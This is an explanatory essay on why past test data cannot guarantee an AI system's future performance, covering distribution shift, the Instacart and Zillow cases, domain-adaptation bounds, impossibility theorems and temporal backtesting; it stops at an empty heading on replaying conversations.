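# Assessing whether an AI system is ready for future inputs that do not yet exist

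## What an assessor must certify, and which data are missing

People who buy, regulate or depend on an AI system want to know whether it will keep working after they start to rely on it. The usual test is to run the system on examples with known right answers and compare the results with a set of requirements. Those examples all come from the past, but the system will have to handle requests that nobody has made yet, in a world that may have changed. Assessing readiness for future inputs means trying to reach a justified conclusion about that later performance without the data that would settle it.

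In mid-March 2020, a sudden change in shopping habits made a machine-learning model at Instacart, an American online grocery service, much less accurate. Instacart's customers order from local shops, and paid shoppers collect the goods. As Instacart describes it, the model estimates the probability that a shopper will find a given product in a given shop. When the estimate is low, the service invites the customer to choose a replacement in advance. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the accuracy measure engineers used for the model fell from 93% to 61%. The model had been trained on several weeks of older shopping data, but customers who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were now stockpiling it, along with wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. Instacart limited the training data to at most the last ten days, refreshed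 the estimates every hour instead of every three, and retuned the model's settings. By June, the accuracy measure had recovered to about 85%.

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), a study of why assessments of AI go out of date, retells this case with two differences. In its version, the system suggests replacements and had been assessed as reliable before it failed. Vanian, whom the study cites, mentions no assessment, and the 93% and 61% figures concern whether items were in stock. Instacart has a separate model to help customers choose replacements. The case therefore cannot show that a certificate failed, but it does raise the question of how useful a certificate issued in February 2020 would have been in April.

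### What a certificate claims

An assessor is a person or body that checks a system against stated requirements. It can be inside the developer, such as an engineer on Instacart's staff, or outside it, such as an independent auditor. A certificate is a formal statement that the system met those requirements when the assessor examined it. Deployment is the period in which real people or organisations use the system. Future inputs are inputs that the system will receive during deployment but that nobody has produced yet.

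The distribution for a period $t$, written $P_t$, records how often each kind of input occurs in that period, together with its right answer. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that the assessor tested on and the one that the system meets in deployment. Let $f$ be the system, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer, and $\ell$ a loss, which in the simplest case is 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss in period $t$ is then

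$$R_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

With this loss, $R_t$ is the share of wrong outputs. If Instacart's measure was the share of correct predictions, $R_t$ rose from 0.07 to 0.39.

An assessor working at time 0 has a sample from $P_0$ and computes the average loss on it, $\hat R_0$. The gap between that figure and later performance has two parts:

$$R_t - \hat R_0 = (R_0 - \hat R_0) + (R_t - R_0).$$

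The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the test gets bigger. With 10,000 independent test cases and 93% accuracy, the usual 95% margin is about half a percentage point either way. The second part is the effect of the shift, which stays the same no matter how many test cases are drawn from $P_0$. In Instacart's case this effect was 32 percentage points, and testing ten times as many orders in February would not have helped an assessor estimate it.

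Strictly read, a certificate issued at time 0 is a statement about $R_0$. Hardly anyone wants it for that. The customer or regulator who receives it takes it to mean that $R_t \le c$ for some acceptable limit $c$ and for every $t$ until the certificate expires, and this is a different claim, one that past data cannot support without a further assumption about how later periods resemble earlier ones. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, place the step from the first claim to the second under external validity: whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which an institution will use the system. Test accuracy bears on that question, they argue, but cannot stand in for an answer to it. (The notation above also holds $f$ fixed; a system that goes on learning in deployment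 changes $f$ as well.)

### Three ways in which the distribution can change

For example, a grocery service might suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. Its distribution is $P_t(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)$, where $P_t(x)$ describes which requests arrive and $P_t(y\mid x)$ describes which answer is right for each. Either factor can change over time, and the two kinds of change pose quite different problems for the assessor.

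When inputs change, which the technical literature usually calls covariate shift, the mix of requests changes but the right answer to each stays the same. For example, many more customers might suddenly need a replacement for toilet paper, while what counts as a good replacement for a given pack stays the same. This shift alone can greatly increase the average loss. Suppose the service gets 5% of food requests wrong and 40% of requests for cleaning and paper goods. If cleaning and paper goods make up 6% of requests, the average loss is about 0.07. If they grow to half of all requests, it is about 0.23, although the service answers each individual request exactly as before. An assessor could have measured both error rates in advance, but she lacked data on the future mix of requests.

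A changed standard means that a different answer now counts as right for the same request. Suppose a customer's usual eggs are missing, and the service offers the cheapest eggs of the same size. Customers accept this for years, until many come to object to caged hens and want free-range eggs or none. The request looks the same in the data, but the old answer is now wrong. The assessor measured the error rates under the old standard, so reweighting them for a new mix of requests would not help.

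A new kind of input is one that could not have appeared in the test data, such as a product that went on sale after the test. An article in Machine Learning Times on ranking replacements describes newly introduced products as a technical difficulty because nobody has bought them yet. The ranking therefore has to rely on catalogue descriptions, and customers may not approve of the results. The assessor has no measured error rate for such inputs and can only guess from products that seem similar.

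Real events tend to mix these kinds of change. In March 2020, Instacart saw a different mix of orders, which is a changed input. Shelves were also empty, so for the same pack of toilet paper in the same shop, the right answer to "will the shopper find it?" was yes in February and no in March. By the definition above, that is a changed standard, though no customer's values had changed. If the model had received a live count of the stock on each shelf, the shortage would have been a changed input instead, because the low count would have arrived with the request. The label therefore depends partly on which data the system receives, so an assessor who uses it has to examine the system's inputs as well as the world.

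### Missing answers and missing inputs

Data can be missing in two ways. In the first, the inputs exist but the right answers do not, or do not yet. For example, a customer has placed an order this morning, but no shopper has visited the shop. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists delayed or unavailable right answers among the main obstacles to checking systems in use. An assessor can work around this by waiting for the shopper to mark the item as found or not found, paying people to judge a sample of suggested replacements, or at least checking whether the new requests look different from the old ones.

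In the second kind of shortage, the inputs themselves do not exist. In February 2020, no one could have collected a sample of April's orders, labeled or unlabeled, because those orders had not been placed. This shortage is the harder of the two, and it distinguishes assessing a system before conditions change from monitoring it as they change. It also explains why the system could not adapt in time. Instacart later wrote that its models react slowly to abrupt change because they first need many observations, which only deployment under the new conditions can supply. The company has since seen smaller shocks of the same kind, including floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

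The property company Zillow tried to fill the gap beforehand. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, a service that bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. The business depended on forecasting what a house would sell for three to six months later. The house is an input that already exists, but the right answer depends on a future housing market, so the money is already at risk by the time the answer is known. On a call with investors, Zillow (2021) said it had tested whether such forecasts were feasible, using historical data and a very large number of simulations. It aimed to stay within 200 basis points, or two percentage points, of breaking even on each home. According to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, results actually swung by about 1,200 basis points, from a healthy profit in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss in the fourth.

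Zillow (2021) closed the service that November, wrote down its stock of houses by about $304 million for the third quarter alone, and announced that it would cut roughly a quarter of its workforce. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," said its chief executive, Rich Barton (Inman, 2021). A pandemic, a frozen market and then a record rise in prices had followed one another within three and a half years, and Barton told investors it would be naive to expect no more disruptions. By the company's own account, the simulations had covered too narrow a range of futures.

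Managers' decisions may have caused part of the Zillow losses, which Brecker and colleagues attribute to an algorithm that nobody had adjusted to a changing market. Investors suing the company allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to buy more houses, and that cuts in contractors' pay led to a backlog of unrenovated homes, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's summary in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024). No court has decided whether these allegations are true; Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date in September 2027. If they are, part of the loss came from people overruling the model, and $R_t$ for the model itself was better than the accounts suggest.

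*Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021) reports the analysis of Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, who also says that Zillow bid above its model's predictions. He adds that a quick offer at an average price attracts owners whose houses have hidden flaws, while owners of better houses turn it down. The houses Zillow bought would then differ from those on the wider market. The system's own offers would cause this distribution shift, so sales records from before the service opened could not have contained it. Zillow is therefore weak evidence about how fast a forecasting model decays by itself, but better evidence that a firm with strong financial reasons to get it right can test on historical data, simulate at length, and still leave out the conditions it later meets.

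### What assessors themselves report

Brecker and colleagues studied how such changes affect assessors. They held 25 interviews with 26 experts between August and November 2022. Fourteen of the experts did technical work in industry, eight were researchers and only four were assessors or auditors. Most lived and worked in Europe, and 22 of the interviews were in German. The team asked what changes in AI behaviour the experts had seen, what had caused them and how they affected assessment. They then coded the transcripts passage by passage, grouped the codes into themes and identified eight implications for assessment. These include the difficulty of telling wanted changes in a system from unwanted ones, rare cases, the return of human bias, and the question of how long a finding stays valid.

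The second of the eight, on future inputs, is that assessors can anticipate or test the external causes of change only to a limited extent, if at all. Customers produce the inputs by using the system, so these inputs do not yet exist at the time of the first assessment. If records of the coming change had existed, the developers could have trained on them. Assessors could simulate the future and test on that, but the simulation would rest mostly on their own assumptions, for instance about exactly how customers' preferences will change. Nobody knows the future conditions in full, and the aspect that turns out to matter may be one that no one thought of. The paper's examples include product substitutions that mislead a system about what customers like, and cultural changes that alter people's ethical views and so the words they use with it. One auditor, the head of an analytics department,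 told the interviewers that social and economic processes rarely stay consistent over time, and that "all we can do is watch input data between two measuring points".

"Cannot" is a much stronger claim than "only to a limited extent." An assessor has no sample of inputs that do not yet exist, which is close to true by definition and did not need interviews to establish. How far well-chosen assumptions can make up for the missing data is an open empirical question, and the answer may differ between a bakery's daily sales and a nation's moral attitudes. Brecker and colleagues evidently do not think the effort hopeless, since they advise assessors to write down which external changes they expect, keep those estimates under review, and simulate possible changes in the inputs. They recommend this as a way to gauge risk, though it would not let an assessor guarantee how the system will perform.

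The study records what experts believe. It includes no experiment and tests no assessment method, so it cannot show whether a given simulation would have caught a given failure. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly argue, without measuring it, that testing present-day systems before deployment finds some classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex settings. The study's interviews are also old for this field. The last took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the systems discussed include a step counter for detecting illness, a forecast of how many bread rolls to bake, and image recognition. Each of these takes a narrow range of inputs, whereas a chatbot accepts any text and so can receive new kinds of input on any day. A bakery's forecasting model might receive one only once in a few years.

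## Why past data alone cannot guarantee future performance

The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed believed that an assessor can test for outside change only to a limited extent. A short logical argument supports the more specific claim that no test using only past data can guarantee low loss in the future. Such a guarantee also requires an assumption, and some assumptions have much better evidence than others.

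### Two futures with the same past

Suppose an assessor examines the grocery service's replacement suggestions in February. She has every past request with its right answer, and she can run the service on any request she cares to invent. In June a range of plant-based meats will go on sale, and these products will soon account for a tenth of all requests. In one possible future, customers like the replacements that the service suggests for them. In another, customers reject nearly all of them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

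1. The two futures agree on everything the assessor can observe in February.
2. The service's average loss stays within the acceptable limit in one future and exceeds it in the other.
3. A test that uses only February's evidence gives the same verdict in both futures or, if it involves chance, passes the service with the same probability $p$ in both.
4. Therefore no such test can be sure of giving the right verdict. It errs with probability $p$ in the bad future and $1-p$ in the good one, and at least one of these is a half or more.

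To be sure of never certifying a service that later fails, an assessor would have to refuse a certificate whenever the evidence is consistent with a future in which the service fails. The evidence is nearly always consistent with such a future, so the assessor would refuse almost every service.

Zhao (2026) proves a version of Premise 2 for new kinds of input in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Suppose some inputs never occur in the old data but do occur in the new, and nothing constrains the right answers for them. Then two sets of right answers can match on every other input and be opposite on these. Learning from the old data alone produces the same rule in both cases, so the rule is wrong on some of these inputs in at least one case. If the assessor ran the service on an invented plant-based sausage, she would learn which replacement the service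 suggests, but not whether June's customers will want it.

The standard can change even when the inputs stay the same. The same requests for eggs can arrive in both futures, with customers objecting to caged hens in only one. Changed inputs are a milder problem. If the earlier error rates of 5% for food and 40% for cleaning and paper goods hold, the average loss will be between 5% and 40%, whatever the mix. The assessor can guarantee that the average loss won't exceed 40%, but she needs to know something about the mix to guarantee a tighter limit.

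Running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) constructs a sequence of programs, each of which passes every test numbered up to $t$ and fails test $t+1$. The construction is contrived, since it uses a different program for each $t$. It shows that a program can fail immediately after a perfect record, but gives no reason to think such failure is likely. Mukundan and colleagues make the more practical point that, for chatbots, a record of past conversations cannot identify the process that will produce users' next messages, because those messages depend on people's choices, the interface and the system's own replies.

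Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, quantifies the limits of past data in a simple world that switches between calm and crisis. Two environments produce identical data in calm periods but lead to different futures, so any method trained only on calm data must have extra loss in at least one of them. This extra loss is proportional to the probability of entering a crisis multiplied by how much the crisis differs from calm. Training on more calm data does not change the extra loss, which shrinks only as data from actual crises accumulate.

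### What the standard bound requires

Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that asks when a rule learned on one distribution will work on another. Its standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and covers yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a customer will accept a given replacement. Leaving out sampling error, it is

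$$R_t(f) \;\le\; R_0(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_0,P_t) + \lambda .$$

The first term on the right, $R_0(f)$, is the loss on old data, which an assessor can measure.

The second term is a distance between the old and new inputs that ignores the right answers. It is defined using a class of rules that includes $f$. Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new inputs. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of rules, is $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. Ben-David and colleagues relate such distances to how well a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones. If the best classifier does no better than chance, the distance is 0, and if it separates them perfectly, the distance reaches its maximum of 2. This procedure requires a sample of the new inputs, but not their right answers. The result also depends on the class of rules. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation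 Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two mixed samples that a nonlinear classifier separates fairly well and a linear one cannot.

The third term is $\lambda = R_0(h^*) + R_t(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the single rule in the class that makes this sum across both periods smallest. Computing $\lambda$ requires correct answers from both the old and new periods.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On new data, the loss of $f$ is at most the loss of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $h^*$ disagree. That rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, it is at most the sum of the two rules' losses on the old data.

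The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example, cleaning and paper goods grew from 6% of requests to 50%, which raised the average loss from about 0.07 to about 0.23. If the mix within each group stays the same, and the class contains two rules that disagree on exactly those goods, then $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 0.44. The bound is therefore at least 0.51, more than twice the actual loss. It is valid but of little use to a customer who wants at most 5% errors.

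A change in what counts as a right answer affects only $\lambda$. Suppose the same requests arrive in the same proportions, so that the distance is 0, but the right answer flips for 3% of them. Any single rule gets each of those requests wrong in one period or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.03. Comparing old inputs with new ones would not detect the change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports the effects of recalibrating after this kind of change in systems that answer some requests and decline others. After a shift of 5%, recalibrating on fresh right answers brought accuracy on the answered requests back to 0.913 but roughly halved the number answered. After a shift of 10%, the recalibrated system declined every request.

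Both $d$ and $\lambda$ depend on $P_t$, and nobody can sample from $P_t$ in February, so the assessor can only assume values for these two terms. Even researchers who do have a sample of new inputs face part of this difficulty, because most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate contain a term that cannot be estimated.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A cleverer learning method might seem able to do without one of these terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this hope fails when the method has right answers only for old data. They considered three assumptions:

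- the old and new inputs are close, so $d$ is small;
- some rule in the class does well in both periods, so $\lambda$ is small;
- the right answer to each request stays the same, so only the inputs change.

A small $d$ and a small $\lambda$ together are enough for successful learning. If either is missing, assuming unchanged answers does not make up for it. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is a case that satisfies the two remaining assumptions but gives the method at least an even chance of producing a rule with a loss of one half or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

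In the proof for a missing $\lambda$, requests lie along a line, with old requests at the odd-numbered points and new ones at the even-numbered points. The points are so close together that a rule that cuts the line in one place can barely separate the two sets, so $d$ is tiny. The right answer is "no" for every old request and either always "yes" or always "no" for the new ones, and the learner cannot find out which. Since no request occurs in both periods, the assumption that the same request keeps the same answer holds trivially in both cases. Whatever rule the learner produces, its losses in the two cases add up to 1. This is the argument from two futures, except that the learner may have any number of new requests without their answers, while an assessor in February has no new requests at all.

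The same paper shows that reweighting old data to match the new mix of inputs, a common remedy, can backfire. It gives two examples that the learner cannot tell apart, because the old data and the new inputs are the same in both and only the right answers to the new inputs are flipped. Reweighting cuts the loss on new data from 1 to nearly 0 in the first example and raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the second.

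These are worst-case results about artificial examples. They show that those assumptions cannot guarantee a method's success, but a method may still usually succeed, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a follow-up by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the data can be new inputs without answers. A shop with a few thousand products might be able to collect enough data, but it is hard to see what amount would suffice for a chatbot that accepts any text.

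### A small share of new requests

Simple arithmetic shows how little novelty it takes to undo a guarantee. Suppose the grocery service gets 4% of known kinds of request wrong, and this rate holds. A share $s$ of future requests will be of a new kind, for which the error rate $e$ is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. The total error is

$$R_t = (1-s)\times 4\% + s\,e ,$$

so it lies between $(1-s)\times 4\%$ and $(1-s)\times 4\% + s$. With $s = 10\%$, the range runs from 3.6% to 13.6%.

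The assessor can guarantee a 5% limit only when $4\% + 0.96\,s \le 5\%$, so the share $s$ can be at most about 1.04%. This assumes that she knows the 4% exactly. If she measured it on 10,000 independent cases, the upper end of the usual 95% margin is about 4.4%, and the permissible share falls to about 0.64%.

The width of the range is always $s$, so further tests on known requests cannot narrow it. Even if the service made no errors on known requests, a 10% share of new ones would still leave a range from 0 to 10%. Knowing $e$ would help. At $s = 10\%$, the service meets the 5% limit as long as it gets no more than 14% of the new requests wrong. An assessor might well find an error rate that low plausible for plant-based sausages, but no test has measured it.

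The share of requests that will be new is also hard to know. In CLINC, a public benchmark of requests to a virtual assistant, requests outside what the assistant is meant to handle make up 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation and 18.18% of the official test mixture, according to *Available Guardrails*. If new requests made up those shares of the grocery service's traffic, its total error could reach 10.0% and 21.5%, respectively.

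The service could pass unfamiliar requests to a person, but it would then depend on detecting them reliably. Zhao points out that a common signal, low confidence in the model's top answer, is unreliable because a neural network can be highly confident about an input that fits none of the categories it was trained on. Better scores exist, but someone still has to set the threshold using representative examples. If the detector is so cautious that the service declines everything unfamiliar, the service will make few mistakes but won't help many customers.

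### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The simplest assumption is that no shift occurs, so that $R_t = R_0$ and only sampling error remains. Stable accuracy over many earlier periods would support this assumption, as would a workflow that tightly controls the system's inputs. But it has failed even where people had reason to expect it to hold. Mukundan and colleagues cite image classifiers that lost accuracy on new pictures collected for ImageNet, a standard benchmark, and pneumonia detectors whose accuracy varied between hospitals. There was evidence that the detectors could exploit hospital-specific details.

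A weaker assumption allows a shift of bounded size. If the probability of any event (involving requests, right answers or both) changes by at most $\delta$, then $R_t \le R_0 + \delta$, because the loss on each request lies between 0 and 1. A service with 4% errors and a limit of 5% can therefore tolerate a $\delta$ of one percentage point. Assessors can also work backwards to find the smallest shift that would break the limit, which is called the system's stability. Evidence for a bound might come from the largest differences between past periods, or from a rule that keeps certain requests out. Zillow's two-point margin around breaking even, a similar bound in money, failed even though historical data and simulations supported it.

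The speed of change may also be limited. If the distribution moves by at most $v$ a month, measured in the same way, then after $t$ months $R_t \le R_0 + vt$. At 0.2 percentage points a month, the service would stay within its limit for five months. A long series of past measurements could support such a figure if it includes turbulent periods. But Instacart's accuracy fell suddenly by 32 points, and no estimate of $v$ from the calm period before would have allowed for that.

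Poudel's model shows why averages mislead here. Let $\pi$ be the share of crisis data in training, $q$ the probability that the next period is a crisis, and $R_{\text{calm}}$ and $R_{\text{crisis}}$ the losses in the two states. The expected loss in the next period then exceeds the loss on the training mix by

$$(q-\pi)\,(R_{\text{crisis}}-R_{\text{calm}}).$$

If a model's loss is 0.07 in normal periods and 0.39 in a crisis, as at Instacart, and the training data contains no crisis, a 5% chance of one raises the expected loss by 1.6 percentage points. The actual increase will be either zero or 32 points. Poudel also tested the theory on 25 years of share indices. A penalty calculated from the share of crisis periods that actually followed had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the real drop in performance. The version calculated from training data alone showed no significant correlation; past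 data could be used to describe a crisis, but not to predict when the next one would arrive.

The most ambitious assumption is that some causal relation stays fixed while everything else varies. In Zhao's toy example, one feature determines the right answer everywhere, while a second tends to agree with that answer to a degree that varies between settings. A rule that uses only the first feature stays accurate in every setting. For the grocery service, the first feature might be a customer's nut allergy and the second a brand's current popularity. Data from varied settings can help distinguish the two, as can experiments that change the suspected cause. But if the second feature happens to behave the same way in every setting studied, it will look as stable as the first. Randomised trials do not remove this problem because, as Mukundan and colleagues note, applying their results to a new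 setting requires an account of which causal relations stay the same there.

Instacart's model relied on a relation between the product, the shop and the chance of finding the item, which changed once shops stopped restocking normally. Even if a relation stays fixed, it must be known in a form that covers the new cases. The impossibility theorems show that assuming "the same request keeps the same answer" is not enough, because this does not determine the answers to requests that nobody has made before.

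### Is this only the problem of induction?

A sceptic could say that this is the problem of induction, which David Hume wrote about in the eighteenth century. Past observations cannot prove what will happen next, so a load test cannot prove that a bridge will stand next year. If the argument from two futures counts against AI assessments, it also counts against every engineering test, yet engineers certify bridges and people sensibly drive over them.

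The same logic applies to a bridge test, which also needs an assumption that links past to future, but the support for that assumption is different. Every measurement made on the bridge is consistent with a future in which its steel loses half its strength next June, at ordinary temperatures and without corrosion or damage. But that future contradicts laws that have survived a vast number of tests on other steel, and those laws also cover loads that this bridge has never carried. An engineer can therefore dismiss it, which removes premise 2. She can also list the things that could weaken the bridge and add a safety margin for them.

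*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies physical systems such as power grids, whose governing equations stay fixed while outside conditions like electricity demand vary. Its method learns from runs under safe conditions, then uses a sample of new conditions to judge whether the system is still stable enough, without observing how the system behaves under them. Even here, the guarantee depends on an assumption, roughly that stable and unstable cases each keep the same statistical profile in the model's internal summary when conditions change. When the team deliberately broke this assumption by increasing amounts, the verdicts stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin.

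No comparable law limits how quickly shoppers can turn against caged eggs, or specifies what might cause them to. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human behaviour has no fixed distribution from which anyone could sample adequately, so a low error in the past never guarantees future performance. Past data alone cannot provide that guarantee, but performance may still be good, because a distribution can change constantly and still change very little. Most people who bought bread last week will buy it again next week, and a bakery's forecast based on that habit may stay accurate for years. But the habit has no stated conditions under which it must hold, so an assessor cannot work out how large a safety margin to add.

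The contrast between physics and people is only partial, since people also decide what to drive across a bridge. Engineers handle this by posting a weight limit, so they can restrict the load without predicting anyone's behaviour. A similar restriction can work for AI. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may justify a definite model of the inputs. The grocery service could refuse to handle products added to the catalogue after its assessment, such as plant-based sausages, but it could not control how its customers' views about eggs change.

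## Using past inputs as a stand-in for future ones

The grocery service has years of dated requests, each of which was once a future input. An assessor can choose a past date, use only data from before it to predict how well the service will perform afterward, and then compare the prediction with what happened. This is called a backtest. A related method, replay, tests a new system on recent real requests before its release. With both methods, the assessor assumes that future changes will resemble those on record. Researchers have measured how well this works over weeks and months, and in a few cases over years.

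### How a backtest works

Say the service has kept its requests from January 2022 to December 2025. The assessor proceeds as follows:

1. She sorts the requests, with their right answers, by date.
2. She picks a cut-off, such as 31 December 2023, and hides everything after it. That includes later knowledge buried in other data, such as popularity figures computed over all four years.
3. She trains the system and chooses its settings on the earlier data alone.
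4. She writes down the error rate she expects in the first quarter of 2024.
5. She runs the system on that quarter's requests and compares the two figures.
6. She moves the cut-off forward by three months and starts again.

By the end of 2025 she has eight comparisons. Each gives the actual value of $R_t - R_0$, the effect of the shift, for one pair of past dates. If her predictions were off by about one percentage point each time, she has some reason to expect a similar error in the first quarter of 2026.

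The standard procedure in machine learning is instead a random split, in which the researcher shuffles all the data, trains the system on most of it and tests it on the rest. The system therefore trains on requests from the same weeks as the test requests, and on some from later weeks. Its score estimates how well it would handle more requests from the period its training data covers.

Future data can also leak into training in less obvious ways. Developers of recommendation systems often test on each customer's last purchase and train on everything else. If one customer stopped ordering in January 2020, the system predicts her last purchase after training on what other customers bought that March. *Time to Split* (2025) therefore calls for a single cut-off date for all customers. In Diginetica, a public dataset of online shopping sessions, leakage affected 89% of the test items under the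 last-purchase method, according to *SplitLight* (2026). The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) concludes that a single cut-off comes closest to real deployment, though it requires reliable timestamps, which some datasets lack.

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022), in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared the two approaches on records of cancer, COVID-19, intensive care and liver transplants. For each past date, they trained a model using only data available by then and tested it on every later period. The score from a random split was mostly higher than that of any model a hospital could have deployed. The random split could also favour the wrong model. On colon cancer survival data, two complex methods beat a simple one for about the first four years after training, then fell behind it.

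A random split can greatly overstate a model's performance even when little time passes. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person walking in an underground mine using only a phone's magnetic sensor. They measured precision, or how often the model is right when it names a place, averaged over all places. For a historic silver mine, they trained 112 model configurations under three splits. The median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 when the test data came from a new phone, and 0.532 when they came from a new person as well as a new phone. When each configuration was compared with itself across splits, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person and phone.

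Much of the problem came from how the team cut up the recordings. The models read overlapping windows of up to 14 seconds, and in the most extreme setting neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their readings. A random split then puts near-copies of most test windows into the training data. Once Platte and colleagues excluded one type of model that had learned almost nothing, they found no detectable relation between how the remaining configurations ranked under the random split and how they ranked on new phones or new people.

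The gap of 0.41 comes from a change of person and phone within one recording campaign, so it doesn't measure decline over time. The team measured that separately by retesting the unchanged models in the mine after 34 months, with a newer phone and a person whose recordings had been left out of training. For models that used the full magnetic signal as the phone recorded it, median precision fell from 0.656 for a new person in the original campaign to 0.422 on the places that were still accessible. Ageing of the magnetic signals explains at most that 23-point drop, and perhaps much less, because the physical markers had been removed and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the reconstructed positions.

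### How much performance declines depends on the task

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark for how model performance declines over time, collected five dated datasets, including school yearbook photographs, hospital records and news headlines. Models did about 20% worse on later data than on data from their training period. That figure is an unreliable estimate of typical decline, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually, and deliberately excluded sudden changes.

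Other results vary widely. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues studied eight language tasks with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They kept the test period fixed and varied the age of the training data, because a fixed model's score can fall if later questions are harder. When the training data were five years out of date, the score for guessing an American politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points out of 100, while the score for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review fell by about 1 point. The difference is not very surprising. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and the ratio had reversed by 2020, but people still praise and complain about restaurants in much the same words.

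How much accuracy a model loses on later inputs also depends on its design. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on data up to each of a series of dates and tested every model on every period. When the task was to classify yearbook portraits as male or female, the image networks that were best on their own period averaged about 93% accuracy there and 79% on later periods. A cruder network fell only from 69% to 62%. The better networks had learned details, such as those around the eyes, that separated the two groups very well in one era and less well in the next. They still did better than the cruder network on average, but the gap narrowed as the test period got further from the training data, and all the models ended up near chance. When the task was to sort scientific papers by subject, nearly every type of model lost only about 3 points.

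An assessor therefore has to backtest the grocery service on its own requests instead of applying a general rate of decline. She probably has to test each type of request separately, since customers' taste in snacks may change faster than their taste in flour.

### Forecasting the next score from earlier ones

Once an assessor has a series of dated scores, she still has to turn them into a prediction. Published benchmark scores usually average over all the test questions, whatever their age. If $a_s$ is a model's score on questions from year $s$, using that average as a forecast for the next year means predicting

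$$\hat a_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} a_s .$$

The simplest alternative is to use the latest score as the prediction, $\hat a_{t+1} = a_t$. Suppose the grocery service's accuracy over five years was 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 92%, and the next year's is 91%. Using the average gives a prediction of 94%, three points too high, and using the latest score gives 92%, one point too high.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested this idea on 19 openly available language models and 12 dated datasets, with tasks that range from classifying patents to rating the severity of software flaws. They gave each forecasting method only the scores from earlier periods and asked it for the next one. They also tried several statistical methods, of which the best was Chronos-2, a general-purpose model for forecasting series of numbers. The average errors, in points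 on a scale of 100, were:

| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using the latest score instead of the average reduced the error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. The monthly gain is probably smaller because each month has fewer test questions, which makes its score noisier. Methods that smooth out some of that noise did better than the latest score alone.

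All of this can apply even when performance improves. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from July 2026. Over time, both did worse at identifying the paper a scientific citation refers to and better at answering questions about the news. In each case, the most recent year was the best single guide to the next.

Old scores can also mislead people choosing between models. When models sorted papers into 172 subject categories, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical average in all 11 years tested, although Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, in its step-by-step reasoning mode, was the best model in ten of them. Qwen had overtaken Llama on more recent papers, but the average still gave most weight to the period before that.

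These forecasts differ from a full backtest because Thomas and colleagues hid later scores from the forecasting method but could not hide later text from the language models, most of which appeared after most of the questions had been written. A model may do better on recent news partly because its training text covers recent years more fully. The researchers could check this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems grouped by month of publication. Using the latest score instead of the average reduced the error there by 45%, or by 39% when they counted only problems published after each model's training data ended. Recent scores were therefore still more useful under the stricter test, at least on that benchmark.

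### Replaying real conversations through a new model

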